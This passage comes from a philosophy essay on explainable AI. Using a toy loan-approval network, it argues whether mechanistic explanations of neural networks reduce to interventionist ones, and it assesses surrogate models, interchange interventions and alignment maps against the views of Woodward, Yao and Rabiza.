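Several of these objections are much weaker when the system is a neural network, because a unit's activity is arithmetic. Once we know the equation for h, there seems to be nothing more to know about the unit's activity at that level of detail. If the order in which a computer adds the inputs matters, we can introduce a variable for each partial sum and intervene on those as well.

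Information about space and time also adds little to an interventionist explanation of a network, because the network's connections already include the information that Woodward adds for biology. A unit's place in a network, unlike a nerve cell's place in the brain, depends only on what it receives and where it sends its output. Exchanging two units in the same layer, together with all their connections, doesn't change the computation. The order of the steps follows from which values each step uses.

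Glennan's objection still stands, since some physical process in a chip must underlie every change in a unit. But a bank could move the loan network to a different kind of chip, which would change the physical process without changing any dependency between the units. A surrogate for the network represents those dependencies and not the chip, so whether it explains the network doesn't depend on whether Glennan is right.

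Complete access also lets researchers test parts in combination, which the reduction requires. For the network with two copies of the hidden unit, the set of interventionist explanations has to include what happens when researchers disable both. This experiment would be dangerous with kidneys, but with a network it takes a few lines of code. The number of combinations still grows very quickly with the number of parts, so in a large network researchers can run any one of these experiments but not all of them.

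Causal abstraction only partly solves Baumgartner and Gebharter's problem. By using two models, it avoids the impossible intervention of changing a whole while leaving its parts alone. The researcher sets Z to 1 in Model A, sets h to 1 in the network, and compares the decisions. But the comparison relies on an alignment map, according to which a value of h of at least 1 counts as Z being 1. This is a claim about constitution rather than causation, because h doesn't cause a further event called Z. An experiment can test the claim only together with the surrogate, and Sutter and colleagues' theorem shows how little such a test establishes when the map is unrestricted.

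Woodward observes that psychologists often diagram the mind as boxes joined by arrows, with little evidence that anyone could change one box without changing the rest. He thinks this is a reason to doubt that the diagrams show real mechanisms. In a neural network, single units trivially pass this test of independent change, since a programmer can edit any weight and leave the others as they are. But a box labelled "compares the amount with the lower price" might not pass, because the units involved may also contribute to other computations.

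For networks, then, the reduction mostly succeeds once somebody has chosen the parts. Interventions can settle what a part does and how the parts fit together, but not which groups of units to treat as parts. Both accounts need a way to make this choice, although a mechanist might claim that interventionism lacks one. Craver's criteria for real parts help the mechanist; one is whether several independent methods detect the same part. Interventionists also have to choose their variables before they can ask what-if questions, and Hitchcock and Woodward criticise explanations that choose them badly. The need to choose parts therefore gives us little reason to think that the two accounts describe different kinds of explanation.

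### Three claims about surrogates

We can now say what each account implies for three kinds of surrogate.

*If a surrogate's inner steps match nothing in the network, only its claims about inputs and outputs are left, and it is merely interventionist.* This is true of the five-split tree, which may still be all a refused applicant needs. But a surrogate can fail as both a mechanistic and an interventionist explanation. The income rule's single step also leaves out how the network combines the three answers, and some of the rule's claims about inputs are wrong.

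A surrogate whose steps survive interventions inside the network can meet both standards, but whether it does depends on which interventions it survives. Model A, whose only inner variable Z records whether at least two answers are favourable, passes all 64 interchange interventions on the loan network. It fails on the earlier intervention that raises the approval threshold from 1 to 2. That intervention changes the network's last step, so it should correspond to a change in Model A's last step. The counting rule handles this easily, but no rule that uses only Z can approve the applicant with three favourable answers and refuse those with two, because Z is 1 for all of them.

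Interchange interventions alter the values that pass between components but never the components themselves, while Woodward's conditions concern both. Model A is correct about the values, and it may be enough for someone who only wants to know where the network holds its decision. But it is a worse model of the mechanism than the counting rule, and a score of 100 per cent doesn't reveal this. Researchers could add tests in which they edit a weight or a threshold and check whether one matching change to the surrogate gives the right results. No surrogate simpler than the network will pass every test of this kind, so researchers would have to say which edits the surrogate should cover.

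If rival surrogates survive the same interventions, it does not follow that interventions fail to fix the mechanism or that there is no single mechanism to fix. The researcher may have run too few experiments, as with the duplicated hidden unit, where swapping one copy at a time showed that either copy is enough. Or the rivals may not conflict. Model A and the counting rule both survive the interchange interventions on the original network because Model A is a coarser description of the same process.

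The dilemma is serious only for conflicting surrogates that pass every possible test that intervenes on the network's values. Model B passed them all after we added an unused unit that identifies each applicant and allowed an unrestricted alignment map. According to Model B, the network checks whether income and debt are both favourable. But we know every weight in the network, and its last step uses only h, so it would be odd to conclude that the network has no definite mechanism.

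The better conclusion is that interventions determine the mechanism at the level of units but don't, without further restrictions, determine which simpler description is correct. Here we have an independent reason to reject Model B. We built the map from Model B's own predictions, so we have no other evidence that the network has a state for "income and debt both favourable". With a large network, it may be harder to tell whether a variable is in the network or only in the map.

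### Many explanations or one standard

Two writers on explainable AI draw what look like opposite conclusions about how mechanistic and interventionist explanation are related. Yao (2021), in *Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI*, distinguishes four types of explanation and denies that any of them replaces the others:

- a diagnostic explanation identifies the mechanisms inside a model that contributed to a particular output;
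- an expectation explanation identifies general regularities in the model's behaviour;
- an explication explanation makes an output understandable to a particular person;
- a role explanation justifies using the model in its social setting.

For the loan network, these might be the value of h for one applicant, the two-of-three rule, a letter that tells her what to change, and the bank's reasons for letting a program decide at all. Yao draws a comparison with ordinary software, where electrons moving in a processor carry out a program, but describing them is usually a poor way to explain what the program does. Similarly, an air-crash investigation needs more than the flight recorder, because the causes may lie in maintenance or the rules pilots follow.

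This pluralism is convincing about the questions people ask, and no amount of detail about hidden units could show that a bank ought to use the network. But it doesn't count against the reduction, because the four types, though they differ in level and purpose, could all still be interventionist. In effect, Yao accepts the third premise by adopting Woodward's account of causes, defining a mechanism's activities as causes in that sense, and separating the four types by where each implies we should intervene.

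The classification is also too generous to some methods. Yao counts LIME as a source of diagnostic explanations, which are supposed to expose a model's inner mechanisms. LIME uses only a model's outputs, so it would treat the two loan networks alike.

Rabiza argues that mechanistic explanations already satisfy Buijsman's criterion of being right about the actual input and at least one input with a different output. Rabiza reasons that Buijsman relies on Woodward's idea of causation, and that someone who knows a network's mechanism can predict what would happen if an input changed or a part were removed. Rabiza adds that mechanistic explanations yield rules that generalise across inputs and architectures.

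The first claim is correct for a complete mechanism. We can work out all eight rows of the loan table from the equations for h and for the decision. But many mechanistic explanations are incomplete. "The hidden unit adds up the three answers" is true and describes a real part, but it doesn't predict any decision without the threshold. The account of curve detection in InceptionV1 predicts how strongly certain neurons respond to a curve, so it satisfies the criterion for those responses but not for the classifier's final answer. Rabiza's claim should be limited to explanations that connect the input to the output without a gap.

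The claim about architectures is weaker. Only the two-of-three rule, as a statement about decisions, carries over from one loan network to the other, and a researcher could have found that rule without looking inside either network.

Even with the condition added, a mechanistic explanation can satisfy the criterion without reducing to it. Buijsman's test covers only inputs and outputs, so the five-split tree and the full set of equations both pass. A mechanistic explanation must also pass tests on internal states and on the components themselves. Those tests are interventionist too, which supports the reduction, but more tests on inputs cannot replace them.
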